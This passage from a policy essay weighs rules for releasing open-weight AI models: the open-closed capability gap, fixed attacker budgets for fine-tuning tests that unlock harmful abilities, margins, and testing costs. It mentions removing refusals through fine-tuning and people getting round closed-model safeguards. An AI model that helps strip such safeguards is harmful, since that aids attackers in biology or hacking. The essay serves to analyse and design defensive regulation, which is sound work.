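The effect of an open release also depends on how long closed models have had the same abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year, using data from 2025.

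The gap between open and closed models may now be about half a year. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptical observers rated it roughly level with the best publicly available models of early 2026. According to CBS News, Moonshot says that K3 still trails the top closed models but beats two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This evidence covers one open model and mostly its general ability, so the gap in biology or hacking could be quite different. Developers may also have stronger closed models that they haven't released.

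The help an open model gives attackers should be compared with the help they can actually get from a closed model. That may be much less than the closed model could give them, because they have to get past its provider, so an open model may add more than a short gap suggests. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people get round their safeguards too.

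The time between releases of similar open models also matters, because a country that blocks M by itself may only gain time until a developer elsewhere publishes a similar model. A six-month delay would be useful if software companies spent it fixing flaws that a closed model had already found, but it would help much less in biology. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, worries that capable models could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years in the best case.

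### Leaving the model alone

Opponents of restrictions would rather act against people who misuse models and companies that host dangerous versions. The International Center for Law & Economics wants governments to keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. It argues that the firms providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. It also points out that the US government's complaint against Moonshot was about fraudulent access to Anthropic's model and smuggled chips, neither of which requires a rule about open weights to address.

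Closed models can also fail, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes the industry letter's warning that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". OpenAI signed the letter late, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the company as warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. Axios adds that closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. That is a reason to be suspicious of their arguments, but the other side has interests too, since Nvidia, which also signed the letter, sells the chips that open models run on.

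The main difficulty is that someone who runs M at home doesn't use a host. Conditions of use can also be ignored or lost. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it, and Tse and colleagues cite research showing that such conditions often disappear when people upload altered versions. Hosting sites clearly don't police these versions strictly at present, since they still list thousands of models without refusals. Action against ordinary companies wouldn't reach the people who matter most. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports Amodei's view that a US ban on using Chinese models would miss its target because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

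Downstream rules can still help, for instance by working through the cloud companies that rent out the computing power the largest open models need. Kapoor and colleagues think it isn't feasible to stop the spread of general image models that run on a phone, but it is feasible to crack down on versions made specifically to produce sexual images of real people. A regulator can adopt rules like these whatever it decides about M. But if the harm could be very large, it still needs to make that decision, because the damage may be done before anyone catches the misuser.

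### Choosing the budget

The fixed-budget rule seems the best basis of the six. It counts M's 58, which anyone with $1,000 and the right examples could reach, and it treats the filtered version differently from the one that merely refuses. Regulators can add a marginal-risk exception for models like R. But the rule gives good results only if the budget is well chosen.

Developers shouldn't set the budget themselves. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with little evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If each developer set its own budget, the least cautious could choose $100. A legislature could fix the budget in law, but would probably be slow to change it. It would be more practical for the law to state the aim and for a public body, advised by people who study attackers, to publish the budgets before developers start testing.

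In setting the budget, the regulator also has to specify what skill and data the attacker has. At $4.50 per chip-hour, $10,000 pays for almost twelve days on a machine with eight high-end chips, which fits a skilled developer in the Tse framework. An expert with a good dataset would get much further in that time than a beginner without one. The assumed attacker may need to vary by field.

Whether the budget should fall as methods improve depends on what it represents. If it represents a fixed amount of work that regulators consider easy, it should fall with the cost of that work. For example, if the cost of unlocking any given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a $10,000 budget would fall to $5,000 after one year and $2,500 after two. This would keep the rule equally strict for developers, but attackers would still have as much money as before. A rule meant to prevent harm should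 therefore use a budget that represents the attacker's money, which would stay at $10,000 and cover more work as methods improve.

A test before release has to allow for this in advance. To find out today what an attacker's budget B will buy in T years, testers should spend

B × 2^(T ÷ h)

where h is the number of years it takes for costs to halve. With the invented rate, covering four years would mean testing M with $160,000 instead of $10,000. If an equally capable open model is likely to appear within a year whatever the regulator does, covering one year might be enough, and $20,000 would do. The shorter period is justified only if other countries really will allow such a model. If they all adopt the same rule, none may appear, and M would remain the best model available to attackers for much longer.

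The same reasoning shows how long a margin would last. M's score rises from 58 at $10,000 to 70 at $1 million. If the rise is even, M gains 6 points for each tenfold increase in spending and reaches 60 at about $21,500. With costs halving every year, an attacker with $10,000 could reach 60 about 13 months after release. With a five-point margin, no model scoring above 54 could be released. A model at 54 that improved at the same rate would need a tenfold fall in cost to reach 60, which would take a little over three years. Regulators could therefore set the margin by deciding how many years it should cover, although they would need better estimates of how fast scores rise with spending and how fast costs fall.

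### Models already released and small steps

A new budget can apply only to models that haven't been released yet. Tse and colleagues say that if a model turns out to be too dangerous after release, mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem. Hosts could remove the model, the developer could warn people whose systems are at risk, and governments could pay for defences. It would be harsh to punish a developer that passed the test in force at the time because someone later invented a better method. The case for punishment is stronger if the developer withheld results or tested carelessly.

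Under the marginal-risk rule, M passes because R is already available, whether or not R should have been released. The least careful developer can therefore set the standard for everyone else. Regulators could instead ignore R and hold M to the threshold, which would keep the rule consistent but may achieve nothing while R remains easy to get. If hosts removed R and few people had copies, M would add more risk, and the case for exempting it would be weaker.

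Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can also add up. Suppose regulators let each new model score up to 3 points more than the best one already available. If that model scores 48, the next four can score 51, 54, 57 and 60. The fourth reaches the threshold, although no single release made much difference. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether the accumulated progress has changed what they can safely release.

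A regulator could avoid most of this with a stricter exception that lets M through only if it scores no higher than R, instead of allowing it to score slightly higher. M would still pass, but a series of releases couldn't raise the score step by step. Errors in the scores could still let somewhat more capable models through, so the regulator might require M to score a few points below R. It would also have to compare them at more than one budget. If R reached 66 for $10,000 but only 67 for $1 million, M's score of 70 would give an attacker with $1 million 3 points more than R would.

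### Who pays for the tests

M cost about $100 million to train, so its developer could easily afford to test it with a $10,000 attack or even a $1 million one. But Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 computing prices, so a $1 million test would add a sixth to that. A university group with a $500,000 model couldn't pay for such a test.

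A test also costs much more than the budget for a single attack. It has to cover the different methods that many attackers will try, which may mean twenty attempts at $10,000 each. Testers also need specialists and perhaps hazardous data that a small developer shouldn't have.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues for identifying which tests are equally effective, so that developers can use the less burdensome one. For M, a $1,000 attack gave the same result as a $10,000 one, so the cheaper test would have been enough, but the testers could learn this only by running both. Regulators would need results from many models before they could tell developers that the cheaper test was sufficient.

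Tse and colleagues want the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those level with them, and a simplified evaluation for those well below. This would spare most small developers the heavier testing. It seems fair for the other developers to pay for computing and staff, since they chose to publish the weights, while a public laboratory keeps the hazardous data and runs the most sensitive tests. The mandatory testing that Amodei wants would spread the cost across open and closed developers.

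No one could run the same tests on every modified version. Casper and colleagues point out that hosting sites already struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that tampering tests are especially hard to run on thousands of models because they take so much computing power. A thorough test of M before release would at least cover much of what modifications within the budget could do, and regulators could reserve new tests for versions whose makers spent more than that.

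### What a lower threshold would cost

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 would have the same effect on M as the five-point margin, and M's users would lose it even if they meant no harm. People who defend computer systems are the clearest example. Hugging Face used open models to analyse the July attack because closed ones refused to help, and Thinking Machines notes that the winners of a US government contest in automated cyberdefence fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws. A model too weak to help an attacker may also be too weak for this work.

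With a lower threshold, researchers would lose access to the internal workings of the models they most need to study. They discovered how shallow refusals are by examining open weights, and many experiments on unlearning and hidden abilities used Llama or Qwen models. Those models would still be available, but outside researchers would find it harder to check whether the same findings hold for stronger ones, unless developers gave them private access.

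There is less evidence on the economic loss. Özcan and colleagues say that few studies have measured the effect of open AI models, so they rely on evidence from related fields, such as a 2024 estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. A regulator can't use this figure to estimate what blocking one model would cost, particularly when slightly weaker ones remain available.

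For poorer countries, much of the value of open-weight models is control. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) explains that a government can copy downloaded weights, run them on its own machines and keep them permanently. Malaysians have described Chinese open models as "something you can control", and Southeast Asia's main regional models build on both American and Chinese ones to avoid depending on either country. Closed models don't offer this security, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed.

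But a country that uses open-weight models still depends on others. Sharma argues that it needs them for the next release and for the chips, cloud services and training that surround the model. China is reportedly considering export controls on its developers' most advanced weights, so these countries could lose access even if the United States never lowered a threshold. If the United States alone lowered one, they would probably turn to Chinese models, and Americans would have less influence over how safe those models were.

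Hosted fine-tuning could replace some of what these users would lose. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says it offers most of the benefits of open weights while letting the provider monitor use and withdraw access. That might be enough for a company adapting a model to a minority language, but it wouldn't be for a hospital that can't send patient records abroad or a government worried about a foreign provider withdrawing access.

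The loss also depends on which ability the threshold covers. If it covers specialist knowledge of pathogens, M's developer can publish the filtered version, which scores about 43 for $10,000 and would still pass at 55. Doctors, translators and programmers would hardly notice the difference. Legitimate users would lose much more under a threshold for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.
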